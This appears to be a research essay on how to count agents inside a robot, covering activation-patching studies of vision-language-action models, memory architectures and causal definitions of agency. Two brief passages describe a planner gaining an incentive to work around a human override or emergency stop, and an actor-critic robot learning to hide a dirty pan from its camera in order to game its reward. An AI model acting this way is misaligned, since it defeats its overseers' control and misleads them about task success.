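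Two networks can form similar representations even when they aren't processing the same scene. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) cites evidence that language models trained to predict text form concepts functionally similar to those of models trained on images and captions, and examines whether models trained through physical action do too. If networks can form similar representations without ever exchanging a signal, then similar representations in a robot's planner and controller are poor evidence that the two share anything.

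To rule out a common cause, an engineer has to change the robot's internal state without changing the world. Suppose the engineer changes the kitchen robot's internal record from "pan on the left burner" to "pan on the right burner" without moving the pan or altering the camera image. If the planner's next step and the arm's reach both shift to the right, both depend on that record. If only the arm shifts, the planner must get the pan's position from somewhere else. If neither shifts, the engineer could read the record, but the robot wasn't using it.

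### Editing the internal states of robot models

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, introduced what they call the first framework for steering these models through their internal activity. Without further training, they changed the behaviour of OpenVLA in simulation and of Physical Intelligence's π0 on a physical arm. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, summarise the effects as changes in speed and in how high the arm lifted. These effects show that the edited activity influences movement, but not that any part of the model involved in planning uses it.

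Grant and colleagues recorded a model's activity during one task and copied it into the same model while it faced a different scene with a different instruction. The model might then do the recorded task, adjusting to where things were in the new scene, or it might just repeat the old movement. They ran more than 420,000 trials, mostly in simulation, on five vision-language-action models and one model without language.

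In π0.5, a successor to π0, the movement resembled the recorded task more than the current one 99.6% of the time, compared with 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA. On a physical arm, the copied activity made the robot switch to the recorded task in all 26 trials in one orientation and 18 of 26 in another. The researchers then moved the block 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials the gripper closed at the old position, on another block if one was there and otherwise on empty air. The copied activity therefore seems to have carried coordinates rather than a concept such as "the red block".

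π0.5 has a vision-language part, which processes the images and the instruction, and an action expert, a separate network that generates the movements. Grant and colleagues overwrote two layers at or near the end of the 18-layer action expert. This comes close to replacing the output itself, so the figure of 99.6% is less surprising than it sounds. The experiment shows something about what those layers contain, but little about whether the vision-language part uses the same state.

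Another experiment by Grant and colleagues is more relevant to that question. With an empty instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 6%, 22% and 62% of trials on three sets of tasks. When they copied in the vision-language part's activity from runs with the correct instruction, success rose to 80%, 70% and 78%, although the last gain was not statistically significant. With the instruction itself, the model succeeded in about 90% of trials. Changing the activity of the vision-language part therefore restored much of the arm's lost performance. Grant and colleagues take this as evidence that vision dominates, but the copied activity may have carried information about the instruction as well as the image.

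They also found that all five vision-language-action models encoded the instruction, but that in four of them it had less influence than vision whenever the scene alone made the goal clear. On one set of tasks, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA succeeded in 96% of trials without an instruction and 99.2% with one. On another set, removing the instruction cut success from 98.8% to 12%. Whether movement depends on the representation of the instruction therefore varies with the task, even within one model.

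*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) likewise reports that π0.5's internal states remained stable when the instruction was altered or missing. It notes that a change of wording can alter a model's internal computation even if the model could complete the task from vision alone. It also warns that attribution patching, a quick way to estimate the effect of an edit, can predict a small effect when making the edit produces a larger one.

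### A narrow link with a large effect

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) traces what passes from the vision-language part to the action expert in π0.5 and two other models, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. The researchers used pairs of cases, such as requests for the apple and for the banana in the same scene. They replaced what the action expert received from selected layers with what it would have received in the other case, and left the vision-language part's own computation unchanged. They then measured how far the arm's path moved:

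E = ⟨τ_patch − τ_o, τ_ref − τ_o⟩ / ‖τ_ref − τ_o‖²

Here τ_o is the original path, τ_patch is the path after the replacement, and τ_ref is the path when the instruction itself asks for the other object. E is 0 if the replacement has no effect in the direction from τ_o to τ_ref, and 1 if it moves the arm all the way to τ_ref.

In MolmoBot, replacing the output of layer 24 alone moved the path more than half of the way, and replacing the output of three neighbouring layers moved it close to 70% of the way. The best group of three layers moved the path more than 70% of the way in π0.5 and more than 40% in MolmoAct2. Most other layers had comparatively little influence. Edits inside the vision-language part showed that activity at the noun in the instruction determined which object the arm went for, while activity in later layers carried the object's location.

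These edits come closest to the ideal experiment with the pan, since they changed both the choice of object and the path of the arm. But they cover only the first moment of each task, and the measured output was always a movement, so they can't show whether a plan stated in words would have changed too.

The researchers then trained versions of MolmoBot with most of the links between the two parts removed and tested each on the same 3,000 simulated trials. In two of the three sets of tasks, a trial counted as a success if the robot reached the goal at any point, even if it later undid its work.

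| Links kept | Training | Mean success |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 | Released model | 46.9% |
| Layers 23–25 | From scratch | 46.7% |
| Layer 24 | From scratch | 45.6% |
| Layer 24 | Adapted from released model | 44.5% |
| Layer 12 | Adapted from released model | 17.8% |

With three links, the model did as well as with 36, within the margin of error of 1.7 points, and needed a third less computation. On a physical robot, π0.5 succeeded in 67 of 100 trials with links at three layers and in 64 of 100 with links at all 18.

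The number of links between two parts is a bad measure of how closely they are coupled. MolmoBot's action expert fits the definition of a module better with three links than with 36, but the information it receives over those three links still largely determines where the arm goes.

### One robot with three ways of sharing

Well before these models existed, roboticists were studying how widely a robot's parts should share information. In *Exploring Design Space For An Integrated Intelligent System*, Hawes, Wyatt and Sloman (2009) report that they first built a robot whose components exchanged information directly in pairs, which made it difficult for more than two components to use the same information. They therefore moved to the design with working memories, and then ran an experiment on how many memories a robot should have.

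Hawes and Wyatt (2008), in *Benchmarking The Influence of Information-Processing Architectures on Intelligent Systems*, argue that comparisons between architectures mean little without the same task and the same measures. They arranged their robot's components for vision, matching proxies and spatial relations in three ways, keeping the components and the task the same. In one design, all the components shared one memory. In another, each component had its own memory, which approximates a robot whose parts only send each other messages. The original design was in between, with one memory for each group of components that worked on the same kind of problem.

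Whenever a memory changes, the software notifies the components in that memory's group, and each component discards the notices it doesn't need. Notices from other memories pass through a filter first. Hawes and colleagues ran each design with and without the spatial components, on scenes with one, two and three objects, 20 times each, for a total of 360 runs.

Components discarded the largest share of their notices when they all shared one memory. When each had its own memory, they received almost no irrelevant notices, because the filters between memories removed them. These two designs needed about the same total filtering per useful notice, and the grouped design needed less. The grouped design also used about 2,000 fewer communication events per run than the single memory, which used about 4,000 fewer than the separate memories.

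Hawes and colleagues call the grouped design a "sweet spot", but they make their claims cautiously. They simulated only part of the vision system and did not measure how often the robot completed its task. They admit that they could have derived the result mathematically in such a simple case. Their software was built around shared memories, which may have disadvantaged the design with separate memories. They also did not try groupings that ignored function.

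The experiment also creates a problem for the shared representations test. The three designs had the same components and behaved alike, but under a strict version of the test, the robot with one memory would be one agent and the robot with separate memories would be several. It seems odd for the number of agents to depend on a difference that doesn't affect the robot's behaviour.

No one appears to have directly followed up this comparison of working memories on newer robots. Research on sharing now mostly looks at sharing within trained networks, and the closest modern counterpart is the MolmoBot experiment, which also varied how widely parts share information. It measured task success too, which Hawes and colleagues had left for later. In both experiments, the widest sharing added overhead without any measured benefit.

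### Coupling over short and long times

Links also differ in how quickly they act. Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of AI, called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them.

Suppose the arm controller keeps two estimates of how far the pan is from the edge of the counter, x₁ from a camera on the wrist and x₂ from the angles of the joints. The planner also keeps two, y₁ in the current plan and y₂ in a long-term map. Each estimate moves towards its partner in the same program at a rate of 1 per second, and towards its counterpart in the other program at only 0.01 per second:

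dx₁/dt = (x₂ − x₁) + 0.01(y₁ − x₁)

dx₂/dt = (x₁ − x₂) + 0.01(y₂ − x₂)

The equations for y₁ and y₂ are the same with x and y swapped. Within each program, both estimates move towards each other, so the gap between them closes at a rate of about 2 per second. Its time constant, the time it takes to shrink to about 37% of its original size, is therefore about 1/2, or 0.5 seconds. The gap between the two programs' averages closes at 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 per second, so its time constant is 1/0.02, or 50 seconds. If the estimates start at 10, 6, 4 and 0 centimetres, they change as follows:

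| Time | x₁ | x₂ | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 10.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 seconds | 7.92 | 7.85 | 2.15 | 2.08 |
| 50 seconds | 6.10 | 6.10 | 3.90 | 3.90 |
| 200 seconds | 5.05 | 5.05 | 4.95 | 4.95 |

After two seconds, the two estimates within each program are nearly equal, but the two programs still differ by almost six centimetres. Somebody who watched only a two-second grasp could predict the controller's estimates quite well while ignoring the planner, and would conclude that the two were separate. After 200 seconds, all four estimates are nearly equal, and somebody who checked every few minutes would see what looked like a single shared estimate. Over these longer times, the controller's average does depend on the planner, but only on the planner's average and not on the difference between y₁ and y₂.

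Whether the two programs share an estimate therefore depends on the period considered. A sensible choice is the time it takes to pursue the goal. The programs share an estimate over the half hour it takes to clear the kitchen, but not over the half second it takes to catch a falling pan, when the controller works alone.

The example assumes that the strength of the links stays constant, which isn't true of every robot. An emergency stop may have no effect on the arm for months and then cut its power almost instantly. Averaging the strength of the links over normal operation would make the stop look like a separate system, even though it can end any movement.

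### Drawing the boundary by control and coupling

Wu and Or (2025), in *Towards Open Complex Human—AI Agents Collaboration System for Problem-Solving and Knowledge Management*, propose drawing boundaries around agents using both coupling and control. Their problem case is a "two-headed" agent, in which two language models share the same resources. An observer can count it as one agent or two, depending on how they group its internal processes. Drawing on another idea of Simon's, Wu and Or look at the interface with the outside world instead of the internal parts. They treat everything behind one coherent interface as one agent, which remains the same agent if engineers replace its modules, provided that the interface and the capacity to regulate itself survive.

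To make this precise, they use a Petri net, a diagram made up of places, which hold things such as information or energy, and transitions, which move or change those things. Every place and every transition has an owner, and the owner of a transition controls whether it happens. For example, when the kitchen robot's planner adds "grasp the pan" to the arm's queue of steps, the planner owns the transition and the arm owns the place. Some transitions have several owners and happen only if all of them allow it, as when one robot hands a hot pan to another.

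A matrix C then summarises the coupling. Its block C_ij shows how agent j's transitions change agent i's places. If every block with i ≠ j is zero, no agent directly affects another. The more of these blocks are nonzero, the more the agents affect one another.

Somebody has to decide who owns what before filling in the matrix, so the matrix can't by itself show how many agents there are. A partial solution, based on near-decomposability, is to try different groupings and keep the one with the least coupling between groups. In the example with the pan, grouping x₁ with x₂ and y₁ with y₂ leaves only links of strength 0.01 between the groups. Grouping x₁ with y₁ and x₂ with y₂ is worse because it leaves links of strength 1. But putting all four in one group leaves no coupling between groups, so the method also needs a rule for when to stop merging.

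If two parts share so much that they always act in lockstep, Wu and Or let the designer's goals determine whether to merge them or keep them separate. A piece split off from an agent is only a module unless it can maintain its own identity and boundary. To count as an agent, a merged system must do the same at its larger scale. The proposal is conceptual and Wu and Or report no measurements, so it is unclear how well it would work on a real robot.

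### Is sharing necessary, and is it enough?

Shared representations don't seem necessary for a robot to be one agent. Brooks's robot behaved coherently even though its modules had no common memory. Its layers did affect one another through the world, because each movement changed the sonar readings that the modules received next. But two robots in the same room also affect each other this way, so counting this as sharing would make the test too easy to pass.

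Human perception supports the same conclusion. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, what viewers know about the lines doesn't change how the lines look, yet nobody concludes that two agents are looking at the picture. Some separation can also be useful in a robot. If an emergency stop relied on the planner's map, it would fail when the map was wrong, which is when the household would need it.

Sharing a representation is not enough to make two systems one agent. Suppose two delivery robots in a warehouse, owned by different companies, read and update the same map. If one robot records a spill in an aisle, the other takes a different route. If an engineer adds a spill that doesn't exist, both robots change their plans and movements, so the map passes the intervention test as well as a single robot's internal state could. But the robots also race each other to the loading bay, and each uses the map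 to try to get there first. They are still two agents because they use the map to pursue different goals.

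## A common objective

The two delivery robots could run identical software with the same instruction, to reach the loading bay first, and still have different objectives. Each copy of the instruction refers to a different robot, and anything that improves one robot's chances harms the other's. The common objective test is whether a robot's parts all work to increase the same quantity, which can't be established just by comparing the wording of their instructions.

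### Three senses of "objective"

People use "objective" for the goal a designer writes down, the quantity a training process increases, and the goal people infer from a system's behaviour. The kitchen robot's designer might have written down "clean pans and no injuries". The arm controller was trained to produce movements close to those in its recorded demonstrations. If it scrubs harder when a pan is burnt, as the people in the recordings did, its behaviour fits the objective of clean pans quite well, even though cleanliness was not part of its training objective.

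The written objective is the least useful for counting agents. A manufacturer could put "clean dishes" at the top of the specifications for a robot and a dishwasher without making them one agent. A written objective can also leave open what a system will pursue. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) discusses a proposal to stop recommendation systems from pushing users towards more extreme opinions. Instead of trying to increase the user's actual clicks, the system would try to increase the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. As this objective is written, the system gains nothing by changing anybody's opinions. But developers commonly build such models from records of past clicks, which depend partly on how earlier recommendations influenced people. The system's policy, the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, would then still depend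 on how users react to recommendations.

Training objectives are not a much better test of whether the parts share an objective. The planner learned to predict text and the controller learned to copy movements, so by this test they share none, however well they work together. End-to-end training, which adjusts every part to reduce the error in the final output, would give them a single training objective, but the resulting behaviour might still fit a different one.

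MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, found a small example of such a mismatch. They measure how well an objective explains a fixed policy π. They first work out how a system would behave if it pursued the objective with some level of skill β and otherwise acted at random. They then choose the β that fits best and compare the resulting predictions with blind guessing. For a single choice between n options, the score is

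max over β of E[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/n)]

where π_β(d | s) is the predicted probability of choice d in situation s, and E is the average over what the system actually does. A mouse that can see a piece of cheese, and goes towards it 80% of the time, scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went towards it would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

MacDermott and colleagues applied the measure to the best policies for a simulated grid, where an agent has to reach a goal region without the wind blowing it off a cliff. As they enlarged the goal region from one square to four, the score for the actual reward fell, because doing well became easier and so gave less evidence of deliberate pursuit. The score for the best-fitting objective stayed high because the policies headed for the nearest goal squares, so they looked like policies for an objective that rewarded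 only those squares.

The common objective test concerns what the parts work to increase, so it needs the objective that behaviour reveals. But behaviour alone doesn't single out one objective. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, point out that anything can count as maximising a quantity that never changes. A more practical problem is that, on an ordinary day in the kitchen, a controller that tries to get the pan into the sink makes the same movements as one that only tries to follow the planner's path. They move differently when something changes, for example when the planner's path misses the sink.

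### Agents as systems that adapt

Kenton and colleagues use such changes to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is very good at reducing the flow of water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

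To turn this into a procedure, they use a causal model, which is a set of variables with rules for how each one responds when somebody changes the others. Object-level variables describe what happens on one occasion, such as which way the arm moves and where the pan ends up. Each object-level variable has a mechanism variable, which describes how the object-level variable depends on its causes. For example, the mechanism of the pan's position includes how slippery the gripper is, and the mechanism of a decision is the policy behind it.

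An experimenter can therefore intervene in two ways. Nudging the pan once, after the robot has settled on a policy, changes an object-level variable, and the robot has no chance to prepare. Oiling the gripper for every trial from now on changes a mechanism. The robot can then learn from repeated trials, and the experimenter measures its new policy once that policy stops changing, although an exact measurement would take infinitely many trials.

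Most work on causality assumes that mechanisms are independent of one another. For example, air gets colder with altitude according to the same physical law in every country, whatever the altitudes there. Agents violate this assumption. If oiling the gripper leads the robot to pick up pans by the rim instead of the handle, one mechanism has changed in response to another, and Kenton and colleagues draw an arrow, or edge, between the two.

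### A mouse on ice

Their simplest example has three variables. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go right (D = 1) or left (D = 0). The floor is icy, so the mouse's new position X matches its choice with probability p. Otherwise, it slips to the opposite side. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability q and in the left-hand square otherwise. The outcome U is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

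A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese in two ways. It can go right and find the cheese there, or slip left and find the cheese there. Its chance of success is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

and the chance after choosing left is 1 minus this. If p and q are both 0.9, choosing right succeeds with probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If the ice gets so bad that p falls to 0.1, choosing right succeeds with probability 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, so a mouse that has learned about the ice switches to the left. A clockwork mouse that always rolls right would do equally well on the first floor, but on the second it would carry on rolling right and succeed 18% of the time.

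| p | q | Success if right | Success if left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.18 | Right |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.82 | Left |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.82 | Left |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |
| 0.5 | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |

The mouse's policy responds both to the iciness and to the location of the cheese, but for different reasons. The mouse wants the cheese for its own sake and cares about its position only as a means of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues capture the difference with terminal edges. An edge from the mechanism of W to the policy behind D is terminal if it passes two checks:

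- The policy still responds to the mechanism of W after the experimenter has cut W off from everything it affects.
- The policy stops responding once the experimenter has cut D off from everything it affects.

The last two rows of the table show these checks. When q is 0.5, the mouse's position makes no difference to whether it gets the cheese, so position is cut off from its only effect. Changing p from 0.9 to 0.1 then gives the mouse no reason to change its choice, so the edge from iciness to the policy fails the first check. The edge from the location of the cheese passes the first check automatically, because U affects nothing else in the model. It also passes the second, because when p is 0.5, the mouse's choice has no influence on its position and changing q no longer affects the policy.

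### Counting agents

The full procedure has two stages. In the first, the experimenter holds all but two variables fixed, changes one of them, and draws an edge if the other responds. Repeating this for every pair gives the whole graph, and the two checks then identify the terminal edges. In the second stage, a variable is a decision if its mechanism has an incoming terminal edge, and a utility, something an agent cares about for its own sake, if its mechanism has an outgoing one. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by a chain of terminal edges belong to the same agent.

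In a precise version of the common objective test, two decisions belong to the same agent if both policies adapt to the same utility, regardless of what their designers wrote down or how their training worked. The answer depends on which variables the modeller includes.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct set of decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions:

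- If one links every decision to those utilities of the same agent that it affects (without going through another of that agent's utilities), each connected group contains exactly one whole agent, with at least one decision and one utility.
- Every agent responds optimally in every situation, whatever mechanisms the experimenter has changed.
- When several policies are equally good, an agent always picks between them in the same order, so it never switches for no reason.
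- Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal edges coming in.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

If some of these assumptions fail, the procedure may still find the decisions, but it can also label other things as decisions. The second and fifth assumptions are very hard to satisfy with a physical robot. No arm controller responds optimally to everything, and an engineer can oil a gripper but can't make pans float upwards when it closes. The fifth is much easier to satisfy in simulation. Kenton and colleagues work through their examples by reasoning and don't run the procedure on a trained system. MacDermott and colleagues also criticise the procedure because somebody has to label the mechanism variables by hand, and because it gives a yes or no answer rather than a degree of goal-directedness.

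### A planner and an arm controller

The procedure in *Discovering Agents* applies with little change to a robot with a planner and an arm controller, although the paper doesn't discuss one. The planner chooses a path for the arm, and the controller chooses the movements. Together these determine whether the pan ends up where the household wants it (task success) and how far the arm strays from the path (tracking error). If the planner adapts to task success, the number of agents depends on the controller.

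The household starts asking for pans to go into the rack upside down. The engineer holds the planner's policy fixed, so the planner keeps sending the same paths, and gives the controller time to learn. If the controller starts turning the pans over, its policy has responded to a change in what counts as success. The same change would alter the planner's policy if the engineer held the controller's fixed instead. Terminal edges run from task success to both policies, so the procedure treats the planner and controller as one agent that makes two decisions.

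A controller that adapts only to tracking error would keep putting the pans in right way up. But its policy would change if the engineer started measuring the error at the fingertips instead of at the wrist. The terminal edge to the controller now comes from tracking error, and the one to the planner comes from task success. No chain joins them, so there are two agents. The engineer has to hold the planner fixed, because otherwise it would send new paths, the arm would turn the pans over, and an observer could easily conclude that the controller had adapted to the household's request.

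If the controller is a fixed program, nothing changes its policy, but the planner can still adapt to the controller. If a replacement controller always stopped two centimetres short, the planner would learn to aim two centimetres further. The procedure therefore identifies the planner as the only agent and the controller as its tool.

| What the controller adapts to | Terminal edges | Result |
|---|---|---|
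| Task success | Task success to both policies | One agent |
| Tracking error only | Task success to planner, tracking error to controller | Two agents |
| Nothing | Task success to planner | One agent with a tool |

The emergency stop is not a decision, because its circuit never adapts. The trained safety monitor that might replace it would be a second agent if it adapted to injuries and the planner didn't. Either kind of stop affects the planner's policy. Kenton and colleagues consider an agent whose decisions a human can override, and note that the agent will generally do worse if it ignores how the override works. Its policy therefore comes to depend on the override, which is how a planner could acquire an incentive to work around the stop.

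Many engineers will find the two-agent result odd, because controllers that follow a path as closely as possible are very common and few people think of a robot that has one as two agents. The result is still useful to them because it shows that a controller adapting only to tracking error will follow a bad path as closely as a good one, so it can't be relied on to detect that the pan is heading for the floor.

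### Adapting with frozen weights

The three cases assume that the parts have time to learn, but most robots leave the factory with their weights frozen. Even if the household oils the gripper, a frozen controller will keep making the same movements in response to the same images.

Kenton and colleagues accept that a frozen policy is generally not an agent by their definition. They compare it with a thermostat. If somebody rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room got cold. But if the designers had known about the rewiring in advance, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, a program that learns by trial and error is an agent during training, but the finished policy usually isn't. They consider this an insight rather than a defect, because simple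 agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

If the kitchen robot's planner and controller are both frozen, then by this test the robot contains no agents, and the nearest agent is at the factory. It isn't obvious how much of the factory to count as part of that agent. Retraining the controller on the same recordings would produce roughly the same controller, whatever had happened to the gripper. The controller would adapt only if people recorded new demonstrations with an oily gripper, so the adaptation depends on those people.

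The number of agents can also depend on how much of the process we include. If we include only the controller's training program, the controller adapts only to tracking error and is separate from the planner. But its engineers chose tracking error because they thought it would help to get pans clean. If the household's wishes changed, the engineers might well choose a different training objective. So if we include the engineers in the process, the controller does adapt to task success, and it and the planner count as one agent.

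A network can arguably adapt without changing its weights. Kenton and colleagues note that people are easy to test because an experimenter can tell them how the consequences of their actions have changed. A language model can be told too. If the household types "the gripper is oily today" and the planner starts choosing pans with long handles, the planner has adapted in the ordinary sense. Whether its policy has changed depends on what counts as an input. The rule that maps images and messages to steps is the same, but the rule that maps images alone to steps is different. The second description seems better for this test, because the message describes a lasting change in how the world works. On that reading, a frozen planner can be an agent in the kitchen, and a frozen controller that takes only images and joint angles can be one only if it can detect such changes from those inputs.

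Requiring a system to "adapt" can also make the test too strict. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that, for almost all decision problems that meet its conditions, one can work out the causal structure and probabilities of everything that influences the utility from how the optimal policy changes under a wide enough range of interventions. The policy of a system that always adapted optimally would therefore contain a complete causal model of its task. No kitchen robot comes close to this, so the test is usable only if it requires adaptation to a limited set of changes, such as different grippers, pans and requests.

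The measure from MacDermott and colleagues avoids the problem of frozen weights because it finds which objective best predicts a fixed policy. An engineer could use it to test whether task success or tracking error better explains the controller's movements. But the scores hold only for the conditions of the trials, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that telling true goals from spurious ones may require interventions like those in *Discovering Agents*.

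### A human and a robot with one goal

The strongest evidence that a common objective isn't sufficient comes from *Discovering Agents* itself. In an assistance game, a human and a robot take turns to act, and both want the human's preferences satisfied. Only the human knows those preferences, so the robot has to infer them from what the human does. In the kitchen, a woman might put one pan on the rack, and the robot would try to work out from this where she wants the rest.

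Each of them makes two decisions, and all four decisions affect the one utility they share. All four policies adapt to that utility, so terminal edges join them and the procedure reports one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mistake. They think the graph of edges is correct and the error comes from the step that groups decisions into agents. The case violates the first assumption of their theorem, that every connected group contains exactly one agent.

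The procedure does not separate the human and the robot from the planner and controller that both adapt to task success. Each pair has several policies and one utility, so if the human and the robot are two agents, the planner and the controller may be too. A common objective doesn't show that the parts are one agent, because the members of a good team also work towards the same thing.

The first assumption can also fail in a way that makes the procedure miss an agent. If an agent's decision affects its own utility only by changing how a second agent behaves, the procedure labels that decision as a chance variable.

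### Attempts at a repair

Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition called sufficient recall might distinguish agents that share a utility. A model has sufficient recall if, for each agent, the edges between that agent's own policies never form a loop. In the kitchen, the robot's best response to the first pan depends on the woman's policy, because her policy determines what she means by putting the pan on the rack. Her best policy depends on how the robot will respond. These two edges form a loop, so a model in which a single agent made both decisions would lack sufficient recall. That could count as evidence that there are two agents.

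They don't develop the idea, and the definition implies that it would solve only part of the problem. If the robot could observe the woman's preferences directly, it would no longer need to interpret her actions, so the loop would disappear. The procedure would then merge her and the robot again, although telling a robot what you want does not make you part of it. The condition could also split the kitchen robot. If the controller receives the planner's message but not the household's request, the same loop arises, because the best way to act on the message depends on how the planner uses words, and the best words depend on how the controller will act on them. If the controller also received the request and whatever else the planner had observed, the loop would disappear. The number of agents would then depend on how much information the parts share, much as it does under the shared representations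 test.

Jørgensen and colleagues instead ask whether a model with one agent predicts the same outcomes as a model with two when an experimenter intervenes. In their example, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ.

If each agent picks its best response to what the other is doing, the pair can settle on both choosing 1. It can also settle on both choosing 0, because an agent that switched alone would reduce the payoff from 1 to 0. A single agent that controlled both choices would always choose 1 for both. The two models make different predictions, so this pair doesn't count as one agent despite having identical objectives. A planner and a controller could get stuck in the same way if engineers retrained each one while holding the other fixed.

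The result changes if each agent has accurate beliefs about what the other wants and assumes that the other will respond to its choice. Each then works out that choosing 1 will lead the other to choose 1 as well, and the pair behaves exactly as a single agent would. So whether a common objective makes two parts act as one depends on how each part takes the other into account. This doesn't repair the procedure in *Discovering Agents*, because Jørgensen and colleagues ask a different question, which is when a group also counts as an agent. A woman and a robot who coordinated perfectly could pass their test and still be two agents.

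## How the number of agents depends on the level of description

A group can pursue a goal that none of its members pursues. In an actor-critic system, a well-known machine learning design, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor takes whichever action the critic rates highest, and the critic adjusts its predictions to match the rewards that arrive. The system as a whole pursues reward, although neither part does. Whether the parts count as one agent or two depends on how detailed the description is.

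### Two agents close up, one from further away

Suppose the kitchen robot can pick up a pan by the handle or by the rim. It gets a reward of 1 if the pan reaches the rack and 0 if the pan falls. With the old pans, the handle always works and the rim never does. Then the household buys pans with loose handles and wide rims, so the rim now earns 1 and the handle earns 0.

| Situation | Rewards (handle, rim) | Critic's predictions (handle, rim) | Actor's choice | Reward received |
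|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pans | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Handle | 1 |
| New pans, critic frozen | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Handle | 0 |
| New pans, critic has re-learned | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | Rim | 1 |

If an engineer freezes the critic, the actor keeps gripping pans by the handle and dropping them, because it responds only to the critic's ratings. Once the critic can learn again, its predictions change and the actor switches to gripping the rim.

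Kenton and colleagues apply their procedure for finding agents to a system made of an actor and a critic. The procedure holds the critic fixed, and changing the rewards then has no effect on the actor, so the reward is not the actor's utility. The actor's utility is Y = Q(A), the critic's rating of the action taken, where A is the action and Q is the critic's list of predictions. The critic's utility is W = −(R − Y)², where R is the reward. This utility is highest when the prediction equals the reward. The critic responds to changes in the rewards only because its accuracy depends on them. No chain of terminal edges connects the two utilities, so the procedure finds two agents.

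A coarser model leaves out the critic and both utilities, keeping only the action, its effect on the pan, and the reward. An experimenter using this model can't keep the critic fixed, because the model has no variable for it. Swapping the rewards therefore includes giving the critic time to re-learn, and the robot's grip changes from the handle to the rim. The robot's policy now adapts to the reward, so the same procedure identifies one agent, whose utility is the reward.

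These results are consistent. In the detailed model, the rewards affect the grip only through the critic's predictions, which are a separate variable. In the coarse model, the critic's learning is part of the process that selects the grip, so the rewards affect that selection directly.

### An incentive that neither part has

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in 2019 that actor-critic systems are a problem for a common way of analysing incentives. The analyst draws a diagram of the system and looks for variables that lie on a path from an agent's decision to its utility. One plausible diagram treats the critic as the only agent. Neither the state of the pan nor the reward lies on the path from the critic's predictions to its accuracy, so the diagram implies that the system has no incentive to influence either. But the robot changed its grip, which got the pan into the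 rack.

Kenton and colleagues trace the mistake to leaving out the actor. Adding the actor isn't enough to get the right answer, though, because this kind of analysis works only for a single agent. A version for several agents would have to capture the joint influence of the actor and critic, and nobody had developed one when the paper was written. The coarse model has only one agent, so the existing analysis gives the expected answer.

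The level of description matters to anyone who checks a robot for safety one part at a time. Suppose the reward depends on whether a camera registers a clean pan. An analyst studying the actor would find only that it takes highly rated actions, and one studying the critic would find only that it adjusts its predictions to make them more accurate. Neither analyst would have much reason to expect that the actor and critic together might learn to turn the burnt side of the pan away from the camera.

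### When a coarse description is correct

Kenton and colleagues call the one-agent model an accurate description but don't give a general argument for it. Jørgensen and colleagues give such an argument. They count a group as an agent if treating its joint behaviour as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. Their definition depends only on behaviour, whereas many philosophers also require the members to have shared intentions or to think about one another.

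Their definition begins with a rationality relation, which lists the policies that a rational agent with a given utility could adopt in each context. A context is the way everything outside the possible agent works. They mainly use a version called best response, in which the list contains every policy with the highest expected utility. Something is an agent, relative to a rationality relation and a utility, if its actual policy is on the list in every context. It is a non-trivial agent if it also responds differently to the same inputs in at least two contexts. A rock counts as an agent with a constant utility, but a trivial one, because it follows the same rule in every context.

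The other half of the definition is causal abstraction, which specifies when a simple causal model is faithful to a detailed one. Two translations connect the models. One, τ, turns outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the coarse model, and the other, ω, does the same for interventions. The coarse model is an abstraction of the detailed one if, for every intervention y that ω can translate,

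P_detailed(τ(V) after y) = P_coarse(V* after ω(y))

Here V stands for the detailed variables and V* for the coarse ones. Making an intervention in the detailed model and translating the outcome must give the same probabilities as translating the intervention and using the coarse model to predict the outcome. If a model can settle in more than one way, the sets of possible results must also match. The two agents in the previous section failed this requirement because they could get stuck on both choosing 0, whereas a single agent would never have got stuck there. In a strong abstraction, every intervention in the coarse model also corresponds to a possible one in the detailed model.

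Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the one-agent model of an actor-critic system is a strong abstraction of the two-agent model. In their version there are two possible states, 0 and 1. Let r₀ and r₁ be the chances of a reward in each state, and let s(a) be the chance that action a leads to state 1. The critic predicts

Q(a) = (1 − s(a))r₀ + s(a)r₁

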